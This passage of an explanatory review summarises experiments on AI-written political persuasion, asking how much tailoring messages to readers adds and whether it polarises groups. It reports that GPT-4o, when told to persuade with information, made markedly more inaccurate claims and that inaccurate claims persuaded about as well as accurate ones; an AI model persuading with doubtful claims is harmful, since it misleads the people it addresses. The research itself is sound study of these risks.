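With better samples, the measured effect of Miller's speech among conservatives fell only slightly, from 13 to 10 points. Studies of environmental messages have often found no effect once they were preregistered and used larger samples. Perhaps the speech had more influence because participants had never heard of Miller and had little else to judge him by. Most Americans have been hearing about the environment for decades, so a few patriotic sentences may add little to what they already think.

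On a familiar issue such as a climate bill, an op-ed that argues from conservative values will probably move conservatives zero to three points further than a good general article would, and zero would not be surprising. A ten-point gain is hard to believe, because climate messages of all kinds average about two points over no message.

Reframing can shift opinion more when the audience knows little about a candidate or proposal. In those cases, the best evidence suggests a gain of about ten points among conservatives and four or five among moderates, compared with a speech about justice and equality. Those figures are for opinions given right after reading, without any opposing arguments, so the effect in a contested election is probably smaller. People who already agree with the position will barely change their views, and the most committed may like the reframed version less.

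These figures are averages for strangers who read a message written for their whole group, so they are a poor guide to how one person, such as a devout aunt, will respond to a letter from a relative who knows her beliefs.

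## How much does tailoring add to a message written by AI?

An AI assistant can be very persuasive even if tailoring adds nothing to its messages, so how much tailoring adds is a separate question. Researchers have studied it much less than how persuasive AI is overall.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised the AI's messages. In the larger experiments that compare tailored with general messages, the gain from tailoring seems small, usually under a point and sometimes negative.

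### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments supported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

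The human persuaders were skilled and well paid. Fifty-six were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each, shifted it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI.

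Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims also persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

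The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

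None of these experiments tested tailoring, because the researchers did not compare an AI that had a profile of the participant with one that lacked it. In the three experiments on opinion, they told every model to persuade by providing information. The AI could respond to what people wrote, but so could the debaters, and the design does not separate the effect of those responses from the effect of the rest of the conversation.

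The human conversations provide some indirect evidence about tailoring. In 71% of them, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so those who appealed to values may have differed from the others in skill.

### Messages fitted to a reader's profile

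The microtargeting experiment described at the start, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, isolates the gain from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts recruited 8,587 Americans and asked each for ten personal details: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and interest in politics. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues while the participant waited. In the tailored conditions, GPT-4 received between one and nine of these details, either true or false, and was told to use them without mentioning them.

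The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with no message.

| Issue | General message | Tailored to true facts | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

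On average, the correctly tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the general ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Tailoring did not clearly help on privacy either. The tailored message beat the general one by 1.65 points, but that difference was not significant, and messages tailored to the wrong person did just as well.

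Giving GPT-4 an extra fact about a reader added an estimated 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. No single fact was more useful than the others, so knowing that a reader went to church helped no more than knowing her age. The tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people.

One explanation is that people respond to political arguments in broadly similar ways. Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different messages. If the argument about self-reliance is the most persuasive one for a climate bill among both conservatives and liberals, the best general message will already include it. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that persuasive messages move most groups in the same direction by similar amounts.

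Another explanation is that GPT-4 was bad at tailoring. It may have lacked information about what a 60-year-old Catholic nurse in Ohio tends to think, or given her a stereotype that put her off. Readers hardly noticed the tailoring. Those who received a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 points more likely than those who received a general one to say it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. If this explanation is right, tailoring by a better model could add more. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with two critics that their result does not rule out AI making personalised persuasion more effective, and suggested that it might be a lower bound.

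Argyle and her colleagues reached a similar result with a different design. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, they recruited 1,862 Americans for a study on immigration and 1,819 for one on how far teachers should bring politics into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against the view each participant had stated, in one of four ways:

- a single general message
- a single message customised to the participant's demographic details and views
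- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions meant to help participants find their own reasons to change their minds

The general message, the customised message and the direct conversation all had similar effects, mostly between 2.5 and 4 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect. The researchers had expected the opposite order, with the general message weakest. Changing people's opinions did not reliably make them more tolerant of opponents.

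The researchers estimated that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. Their result is therefore evidence against a large gain from customising a message, but it does not rule out a gain of half a point or even one point.

The experiment also tested a narrow kind of tailoring. The customised messages differed from the general ones in presentation but made much the same case. When the researchers had a model summarise each message's main argument in one sentence, the summaries from the different conditions largely overlapped. The researchers wanted this so they could study customisation without also changing the arguments. But a campaigner who asks for a case built on stewardship instead of harm is asking for a different argument, and the experiment provides less evidence about the effect of that kind of change.

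### Messages in a party's voice

A request for a message aimed at conservatives is closer to the experiment in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told GPT-4 to argue with the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, regardless of which position it was defending. They expected this to combine the benefits of moral reframing with people's tendency to trust those who resemble them.

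The 4,955 participants were split almost equally between the two parties. Each read messages about vaccine mandates, whether American elections are rigged, and the deportation of illegal immigrants. Some participants saw messages in favour of all three propositions and others saw messages against them. The messages came from GPT-4 in the voice of the reader's own party, GPT-4 in the other party's voice, GPT-4 with no assigned role, or political consultants.

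Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were 1.23 points more persuasive than GPT-4's ordinary messages when they argued in favour, and 1.28 points less persuasive when they argued against. Neither difference was significant, and the two average almost exactly zero.

Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were slightly more persuasive than messages in the other party's voice, by 1.71 points for arguments in favour and 0.58 points for arguments against, but these differences could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on some issues. For example, the claim that elections are rigged was 4.26 points more persuasive in the voice of the reader's own party.

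This was a weak test of identity-matched messages, because readers recognised the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time. The researchers had told it not to name that party or refer openly to liberals or conservatives, because earlier work had found that such cues are persuasive on their own. A message that begins "As a lifelong Republican" might therefore gain more from identity matching than these did, but it would be deceptive unless the writer was a lifelong Republican.

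GPT-4's untailored messages again did well, beating the consultants' by 3.01 points when arguing in favour and by 2.35 when arguing against, although the advantage appeared only on right-leaning positions. The eight consultants, all Democrats, wrote their messages alone, whereas campaigns often have teams work on a message for weeks.

### Conversations fitted to the person

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, gives the most precise estimate of the gain from tailoring. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

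The researchers tried three ways of fitting the conversation to the person. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating of the position and their own explanation of it. In another, they trained models on past conversations and details of the people in them, such as age, ideology and party. In the most elaborate, a second model used all this information to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would persuade the participant most, and sent that one.

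Averaged over the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. Personalisation therefore made the AI more persuasive, but only by about 5%. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even small effects can matter when a campaign reaches a very large audience.

Other changes mattered much more than tailoring. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. Holding a conversation instead of showing people a fixed message added 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 with GPT-4.5.

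The study also tested moral reframing, one of eight strategies that the researchers randomly assigned to the models. Models told to use it persuaded people significantly less than models given the basic instruction. This makes it seem less likely that an assistant will succeed where specialists writing reframed messages by hand have often failed. Models may be poor at reframing, or appeals to values may displace facts that would have been more persuasive.

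But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A company worried about persuasive falsehoods would therefore achieve little by restricting tailoring, since the restriction would still allow general messages full of doubtful claims.

A conversation probably gains more than the 0.43 points from adapting to the person, because the experiment measures only what a profile adds, and a model without a profile can still learn from the replies. If a participant writes that she worries about her grandson's rent, both the personalised and the ordinary model can talk about rent.

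One pair of experiments tested whether appealing to a person's values adds to the effect of tailored information. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. In one kind of AI conversation, the model tailored its information to the claim that the participant had described, and in the other it also appealed to the participant's values. Both kinds reduced people's confidence in their claims more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

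Both conversations were tailored to what the participant believed, so the study does not compare tailored messages with general ones. It does suggest that answering a person's actual reason for their view is enough, and that adding an appeal to their values contributes little. For the letter to the devout aunt, telling the assistant what she has said about refugees may be more useful than telling it that she is devout.

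### Why some studies found larger gains

Other researchers have concluded that tailoring works well. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported that personalised messages had significantly more influence across seven small studies totalling 1,788 participants. They matched messages, including phone advertisements and political appeals for climate action, to traits such as personality, ideology and moral foundations.

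In their first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. One advertisement in a pair was for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the first. The researchers found similar patterns for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. In a follow-up with 471 people, these preferences largely persisted even when participants knew an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities.

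These results conflict less with the null results than they seem to, because they compare a message matched to the person with a mismatched one, rather than with a general one. An extravert who prefers the extravert's advertisement to the introvert's might like a good general advertisement just as much. The experiments with attacks on Trump and Clinton had the same problem.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also had no general message for comparison. They showed British participants ten political advertisements from Facebook and asked how persuasive each one was. People gave higher ratings to advertisements whose language matched their own level of openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a taste for novelty. They then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness.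 The effect of matching was smaller with ChatGPT's versions than with the original advertisements, and with GPT-3's it narrowly missed statistical significance.

Simchon and colleagues ran a simulation to show what such a small effect might mean. For every 100,000 people, 2,490 more rated an advertisement above the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale when it matched them perfectly than when it was a typical mismatch. They noted that such numbers can decide elections. But the scale measured how persuasive people thought an advertisement was, and someone can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their opinion or their vote. Simchon and colleagues defended the measure by citing a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41, a moderate link that leaves much of the variation unexplained. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues later found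 that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched advertisements (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, often cited as evidence for personalisation, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to. This comparison does not separate the effect of that information from the AI's general advantage over humans. The UK experiments found that newer models with no profile of the person beat even champion debaters, so a victory over human debaters is not evidence of a large gain from tailoring.

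The strongest evidence for a substantial gain comes from Tappin and colleagues. According to Argyle and her colleagues, Tappin's team tested a set of messages on people beforehand and used machine learning to work out which message persuaded which kind of person, rather than relying on an AI to guess what each group would like. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) cites an experiment, apparently this one, in which targeted messages did up to 70% better than the best general message. The best general message is a fair baseline, and the relative gain is far larger than the 5% in the British conversations. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, however, the advantage depended on the issue.

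A gain of 70% can still be only a few points. If the best general message moves people by three points, a message that does 70% better moves them by 5.1. But Tappin's result suggests that the data used for tailoring matter more than the number of facts about each reader. A party that tests twenty messages on thousands of voters learns how each group responds, while a volunteer who tells an assistant that the readers are retired churchgoers gets only the model's untested prediction of what will persuade them. The party can run such tests even if an assistant refuses to write for named groups, because it can ask for twenty general messages and then measure which groups each one persuades.

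*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested tailoring in charity appeals written by people or by GPT-4.5. In two experiments, Americans read six short social media posts from cancer charities and could give away some of a ten-cent bonus. The posts were general, matched to the reader's combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity, or mismatched, meaning written for people with a different combination. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might read mismatched posts written for young, left-wing women who are not religious.

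In the first experiment, with 658 participants, matched posts did not raise significantly more than general ones. In the second, with 642, matched posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average and general posts 11.1%, a significant gain of 2.6 points. AI-written posts received 13.3% and human-written ones 10.5%, so tailoring had about as large an effect here as having an AI write the post.

This gain may not carry over to politics. Participants saw all six posts on one page and divided a tiny sum between them, so a slight preference could decide where the money went. A voter who gets a text message about housing usually sees only one version of it. Matched AI-written posts also weren't rated more persuasive than general ones. In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's general posts 4.94 on a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, its matched posts 4.93, and its mismatched posts 4.55.

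### When a message reaches the wrong person

The low rating for mismatched posts matters because campaigns sometimes misclassify people. A party may infer from a woman's name and postcode that she goes to church when she has not been for thirty years. A general message avoids this risk, so tailoring is only worthwhile if it gains more among people the campaign classifies correctly than it loses among the rest.

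Suppose a matched message gains *g* points over a general message, and a mismatched one loses *l* points. If the campaign classifies a share *p* of people correctly, the average benefit of tailoring is *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*. Tailoring therefore helps on average only when *p* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a matched message is one point more persuasive than a general message and a mismatched one is three points less persuasive. The campaign has to classify more than 75% of people correctly for tailoring to be worthwhile. If it classifies 80% correctly, the average benefit is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points. At 70%, tailoring makes its messages 0.2 points less persuasive on average.

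Three of the experiments above included matched, general and mismatched messages, so their average results can go into the same formula. The table shows the political results in points of opinion and the charity result in points of the bonus.

| Messages | Matched, compared with general | Mismatched, compared with general | Share to classify correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political messages fitted to a profile | −1.4 | −3.1 | Tailoring never pays |
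| Messages in a party's voice, arguing in favour | +1.2 | −0.5 | More than 28% |
| Messages in a party's voice, arguing against | −1.3 | −1.9 | Tailoring never pays |
| Charity posts, second experiment | +2.6 | −0.1 | More than 4% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages, and most of the differences behind it could be due to chance. The two clearest differences are the 3.1-point loss from political messages fitted to the wrong profile, which makes tailoring look risky, and the 2.6-point gain from matched charity posts, which makes it look nearly free of risk.

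The gain of 0.43 points from the British conversations is a firmer starting point. If a mismatch reduces persuasion by the same amount, a campaign has to be right about more than half of its audience for tailoring to help on average. If a mismatch reduces it by three points, as in the microtargeting experiment, the campaign has to be right about more than 87%. This calculation is only an illustration, since one study used conversations and the other fixed messages. But it shows that when the gain is this small, the case for tailoring depends mostly on how much a mismatch reduces persuasion.

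In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner used survey experiments with American voters, conducted before AI could write the messages, to compare candidates' appeals to particular groups with broader ones. Voters rarely preferred an appeal to their own group over a general message. Voters who received an appeal meant for another group penalised the candidate enough to cancel out the benefits of targeting.

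Their result implies a considerable loss, but it concerns open appeals to a group. A non-member who receives a promise to stand up for union members can tell that the candidate meant it for someone else. GPT-4 had instructions to hide its tailoring, and readers who don't notice that a message was meant for someone else have less reason to resent it. Even so, the messages tailored to false facts about the reader did only half as well as the general ones, perhaps because they used arguments that mattered to other people.

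Ordinary mistakes may do less damage than the ones in these experiments. The charity posts got nearly everything about the reader wrong, while a campaign with a decent voter file is more likely to get a woman's age right and her religion wrong. But a campaign can know for certain that she is a Republican and still misjudge her values.

A writer can also reach the wrong people by publishing a message where anyone can read it. Some of the people who read the op-ed for conservatives will be liberals. If the piece gains one point among conservatives and loses one among liberals, it does better than a general article only if conservatives make up more than half of its readers. The campaigner can reduce the risk by choosing a newspaper with mostly conservative readers, or by appealing to values that put nobody off.

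The forty text messages carry the most risk, because the campaign has to assign every voter to a segment and some of those assignments will be guesses. A tailored message might gain about half a point with each voter in the right segment and lose up to three points with each voter in the wrong one. A campaign that can't check its data would probably do better to send everyone the best of the forty.

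The risk is much lower for the aunt, whose relative knows what she believes, and for the 67-year-old Baptist Republican, who supplies the details and can correct the assistant when it guesses wrong. If he says he cares more about border security than scripture, the assistant can leave scripture out of its next reply.

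## Does tailoring push groups apart?

Whether a tailored message drives two groups apart depends mainly on which position it supports. A writer can appeal to conservative values to strengthen conservatives' opposition to a climate bill or to win their support for it. The choice of position affects issue polarisation, the distance between the groups' opinions. Affective polarisation, the dislike between the groups, can change independently.

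### Strengthening a view or challenging it

Suppose support for a climate bill averages 30 out of 100 among conservatives and 70 among liberals. The table shows what happens to the 40-point gap if a typical message moves its readers by three points. All the numbers are invented.

| Who receives what | Conservatives | Liberals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Each group gets arguments for the view it already leans towards | 27 | 73 | 46 |
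| Each group gets arguments for the other group's view | 33 | 67 | 34 |
| Only conservatives get a message, and it supports the bill | 33 | 70 | 37 |
| Everyone gets the same case for the bill, and it moves everyone equally | 33 | 73 | 40 |
| Everyone gets the same case for the bill, but it moves liberals more | 31 | 74 | 43 |

The gap grows to 46 when the bill's opponents write to conservatives about self-reliance and its supporters write to liberals about fairness. It shrinks to 34 when the opponents write to liberals and the supporters write to conservatives. In both cases, every message is tailored to the values of the group that receives it.

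A general message can also widen the gap if it works best on people who already agree with it. In three surveys by Robb Willer of Stanford University and his colleagues, participants read messages supporting policies such as gun control and a carbon tax. Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that the AI-written messages had their strongest effects on people who already supported the policy.

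Tailoring itself probably changes the gap between groups very little. If it moved each group less than half a point further than general arguments would, as in the British conversations, the gap would differ by less than one point.

Moral reframing is usually used to argue against what its audience believes, so when it works, as the purity text did in 2013, it should narrow the gap between groups. Campaigns also write to their own supporters to raise money or get them to vote, and those messages are more likely to widen the gap.

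### Moral and angry language

A message can also change how firmly people hold an opinion. Psychologists call an attitude moralised when people connect it to their basic beliefs about right and wrong. Someone who opposes a bill because it costs too much may accept a cheaper version, but someone who thinks the bill is immoral probably won't.

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments on new technology. Moral arguments persuaded people and made their attitudes more moralised. Practical arguments, which described the technology as expensive and inefficient, also persuaded people but made their attitudes less moralised.

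The last of the three experiments, with 1,015 participants, also measured willingness to compromise. Participants answered questions about a political candidate and a manager, and played a game with money at stake. Moral messages made people less willing to compromise, in both their answers and their behavior.

These messages all argued in the same direction, and the researchers did not send different ones to different groups. The experiments therefore show that moral language can harden opinions, but not that it widens the gap between groups. But if two opposing campaigns both used moral language, their supporters might find it harder to reach a deal even if their average opinions stayed the same distance apart.

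The political scientist Scott Clifford found that emotional messages can also polarise opinions. His *How Emotional Frames Moralize and Polarize Political Attitudes* reports three experiments on emerging debates about food, in which persuasive messages made people see the issues in more moral terms, which in turn made their opinions more polarised. The effect of reading a single message lasted at least two weeks. Anger and disgust helped explain why people saw the issues in more moral terms, but only anger seemed to explain the polarisation. These explanations are less certain than the main result because they rest on statistical links between people's feelings and their opinions.

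Food policy was a fairly new subject, so many participants may not have had settled opinions. The same messages might have less effect on views about abortion, which most people already see as a moral issue.

The evidence on dislike between groups is less direct. Earlier research cited in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive* links moralised attitudes to anger and intolerance of people who disagree. Moral messages could therefore plausibly increase affective polarisation, but these experiments did not establish that they do.

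The 2013 purity text made conservatives feel disgust, an emotion Clifford connects with moralisation. A text like that could bring conservatives closer to liberals on the environment while making both sides less willing to bargain over the details. A campaigner who wants to avoid this can ask for an op-ed about lower energy bills instead.

### A chatbot that argues for the middle

The narrowing case in the table resembles an experiment by Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), Walter tested whether a chatbot could move people on both sides of an issue towards the middle.

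In the first of two trials, in December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much their government should support Ukraine. The seven-point scale ran from ending all support to doing whatever it took for Ukraine to win. Walter excluded people who chose the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level. Everyone else could chat for six minutes with GPT-4o, which was given only their initial opinion.

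For about half the participants, the chatbot argued for the midpoint. It used arguments such as the value of American trade with a stable Europe for people who wanted less support, and arguments such as the danger of escalation with a nuclear power for people who wanted more. This is tailoring to a person's opinion, which often goes with party, rather than to their group.

About 33% of these participants moved closer to the middle, compared with 9% of the control group. Most people in both groups did not move. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%, from 1.86 scale points to 1.58. Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again about a month later, disguising the survey as an unrelated study, and the chatbot still had a significant effect.

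Walter summarises the result as a fall in polarisation of about 20 percentage points, which makes it sound larger than it was. The chatbot moved people 0.39 scale points closer to the middle than the control group, or about 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Walter describes the control group's chatbot as neutral, but it had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in the opinion they already had. This is close to the widening case in the table, yet the gap between liberals and conservatives in this group barely changed, from 1.80 to 1.84. Perhaps people had heard most of the supporting arguments before. Some had also started at the end of the scale and could not move further out. Six minutes of agreement may do little harm, but the trial can't show what months of it would do.

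The effects on dislike were weaker. Walter asked about people with a very different opinion on Ukraine, rather than about the opposing party. Compared with the control group, participants who had talked to the moderating chatbot said they understood such people better, but they felt no warmer towards them and were no more likely to think they shared moral values with them.

The second trial, in August 2025, was about immigration and had 838 participants. Some talked to the AI, and others to a person who could earn a $1 bonus for moving them towards the middle. The rest read a list of arguments for and against reducing immigration. Average distance from the scale's midpoint fell by 0.14 points with the AI, 0.10 with human persuaders and 0.24 with the list. The differences between the three were not significant, and the fall with human persuaders could have been due to chance.

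This trial had no control group that received nothing. People who start away from the middle may drift towards it when they answer the same question twice, so the conversations and the text may not have caused the whole change. Still, a fixed list of arguments from both sides did at least as well as a chatbot that could adapt to each person.

People who talked to the AI agreed slightly more that their opponents shared their moral values, by 2.9 points out of 100. But the improved understanding seen in the Ukraine trial did not recur. When participants could share a dollar with someone from the other side, each of the three groups gave an average of 20 to 25 cents.

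### Changing opinions without reducing dislike

Opinions also changed more reliably than tolerance of opponents in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*.

Tone may explain part of this. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans in total. A chatbot argued against whichever of four views each person held most strongly, on subjects such as gun regulation and the budget deficit. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's view, made its own points tentatively and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

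With the two experiments combined, both the blunt chatbot and the listening one made people's opinions less extreme than the control group's, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference was not significant in the first experiment alone. Feelings towards people who disagreed depended much more on tone. People who had talked to the listening chatbot felt warmer towards them than the control group did, and people who had talked to the blunt one felt colder. So a blunt campaigner could persuade someone about gun policy but leave them with a greater dislike of people on the other side.

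Opinions on immigration and gun control may also respond to tone. Wippell's *What Drives Polarization* describes experiments in which Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu used GPT-3 to write counterarguments for each participant. Velez and Liu concluded that how people argue matters as well as the subject.

Feelings can also improve when opinions don't change. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. They randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant. They compared each of the other groups with people whose chatbot spoke as a member of their own party and agreed with them.

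Before the conversation, participants rated their own party 47.5 degrees warmer than the other on average. Talking to a member of the other party who agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 degrees, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 degrees, but mostly because they felt colder towards their own party. Neither conversation changed their opinions on the issue.

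This complicates the case for identity-matched authors. If a conservative writes the op-ed for the climate bill, the gap between how conservative readers feel about their own party and about liberals may shrink. But it may shrink because they become disappointed with conservatives, which isn't what most people who want to heal divisions hope for. The effects on feelings had also disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later.

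In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue about a political issue, most of them with a chatbot that took the opposite position. People who defended their own view, and so met arguments against it, moderated their opinions more than those who played devil's advocate. The difference between their feelings about people who agreed with them and people who disagreed also shrank more. But disliking the other side less may not mean having a healthier attitude to democracy.

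However, their support for democratic norms fell compared with that of people who wrote an essay defending their own view without a chatbot. Only 58 participants wrote either kind of essay, so this result is tentative.

### When readers think an AI wrote the argument

People may be more willing to listen to an opposing argument if they think it comes from an AI. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) tested this in four experiments with 2,061 participants in total. Within each experiment, everyone read the same kind of message against their own view, such as a case against vaccination for someone who supported it. The researchers prepared the messages but told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had.

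When people thought an AI had written the argument, they were more open to it and more willing to share it and look for more information. In the fourth experiment, which measured affective polarisation, people felt less animosity towards the other side when they thought the author was an AI. Participants saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

People can be open to an argument without accepting it, so these results don't show that labelling a message as AI-written would narrow the gap in opinions. Walsh reports that Willer's team found that AI-written and human-written messages were about equally persuasive when readers didn't know the source.

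Most of the messages people ask assistants to write would also lack this benefit. An op-ed that a campaigner publishes under their own name has a human byline, even if an AI drafted it. If a party openly sends texts written by AI, readers who think the AI isn't trying to persuade them are mistaken, because the party told it to. The 67-year-old who asks an assistant to change his mind comes closest to the experiments, because he knows he is talking to an AI. But he also knows it is trying to persuade him, since he asked it to.

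### Losing a shared debate

In the longer term, groups that receive different messages may stop taking part in the same debate. If a party writes to pensioners only about pensions and to students only about rents, each group may vote for it without learning what it promised the other. Each may also stop understanding why the other votes as it does, and put it down to selfishness or stupidity.

Such a loss might not show up as issue polarisation. Walter's Ukraine chatbot illustrates how people's opinions could converge even as they heard conflicting arguments. Its instructions included telling people who wanted less aid that America was not paying all that much, about 0.35% of its annual economic output, and telling people who wanted more aid that America was already paying a lot, about $175 billion. Walter had all the arguments fact-checked, and the two figures covered different periods and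 kinds of support.

A chatbot that tailors its arguments could lead two neighbours to support keeping aid at its current level, one believing it is cheap and the other believing it is expensive. They would agree until someone proposed changing the budget. If they compared what the chatbot had told them, they might also trust it less.

None of the experiments described here could detect the loss of a shared debate, because they measured individuals after one or two sessions. A better test would compare towns that had heavily tailored campaigns with towns that didn't, over several elections. Researchers could ask residents what the parties had promised other groups and why people voted for the other side.

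The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who also measured how far apart people thought the parties were on the issue they discussed. Talking to an opponent who agreed with them reduced this perceived gap by 9.6 points from an average of 49.5, but the reduction did not last until the follow-up survey. If tailored campaigns mean that people hear less from opponents who partly agree with them, they may keep exaggerated ideas about those opponents. However, the experiment did not test what happens when people stop hearing from the other side.

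Willer is concerned about the volume of AI-generated content. In 2025 he told Walsh that foreign or domestic groups might flood social media with it during the 2026 midterm elections to divide Americans further. He also said the persuasive effects in his studies were small and would not destabilise society by themselves. His warning is a reasonable forecast from those studies, but they did not test it.

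Tailored messages may not do this much damage. Voters have long read different newspapers and received different leaflets, and most still see national news and talk to people outside their own group. AI makes it much cheaper to produce forty versions of a message instead of four. But tailoring usually adds little persuasive power, so a campaign would lose little of it by sending everyone the same arguments.

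### More and less worrying kinds of tailoring

The op-ed for conservatives is one of the less worrying requests. It argues against what many of its readers think, so any effect it has should narrow the gap in opinion, and anyone can read it. Whether it increases dislike between groups depends on how the campaigner wants it written. Conceding what conservatives get right about energy prices is safer than mocking people who drive trucks.

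The letter to the aunt and the conversation with the 67-year-old also challenge the reader's view, assuming the aunt is sceptical about refugees. Neither is likely to polarise public debate. In both, the assistant can acknowledge the reader's concerns before answering them, as Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot did. It should be careful with moral pressure in the aunt's letter, because telling her that her faith demands a particular refugee quota might persuade her but could also lead her to see relatives who disagree as bad Christians.

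The leaflet for older homeowners is more worrying, especially if the party sends it to people who already lean its way. It would then strengthen their view and give them a reason to resent whoever might move in. Clifford's results are about anger and disgust, so they don't show that fear alone polarises people. But a leaflet about what "the other side" will do to someone's street can easily make that person angry as well as afraid.

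The dairy farmer's post could have a similar effect if most of its readers already oppose the carbon tax. A story about a ruined family farm is likely to make them angry at the people who support the tax.

The forty text messages are the hardest to judge, because the list of segments doesn't show how the campaign will use them. It might explain its housing policy to doubtful voters, or tell forty groups of supporters that its opponents despise them. Even if every text were polite and aimed at doubtful voters, each group would see only its own version unless the campaign published the rest.

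## Does tailoring respect the audience's judgment?

Some people would object to tailored messages even if the messages changed few minds and divided nobody. They think a campaign should give voters reasons, and that studying a group to find out what will move it treats people like machinery. Whether this objection is fair to a particular message depends on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and philosophers disagree about that.

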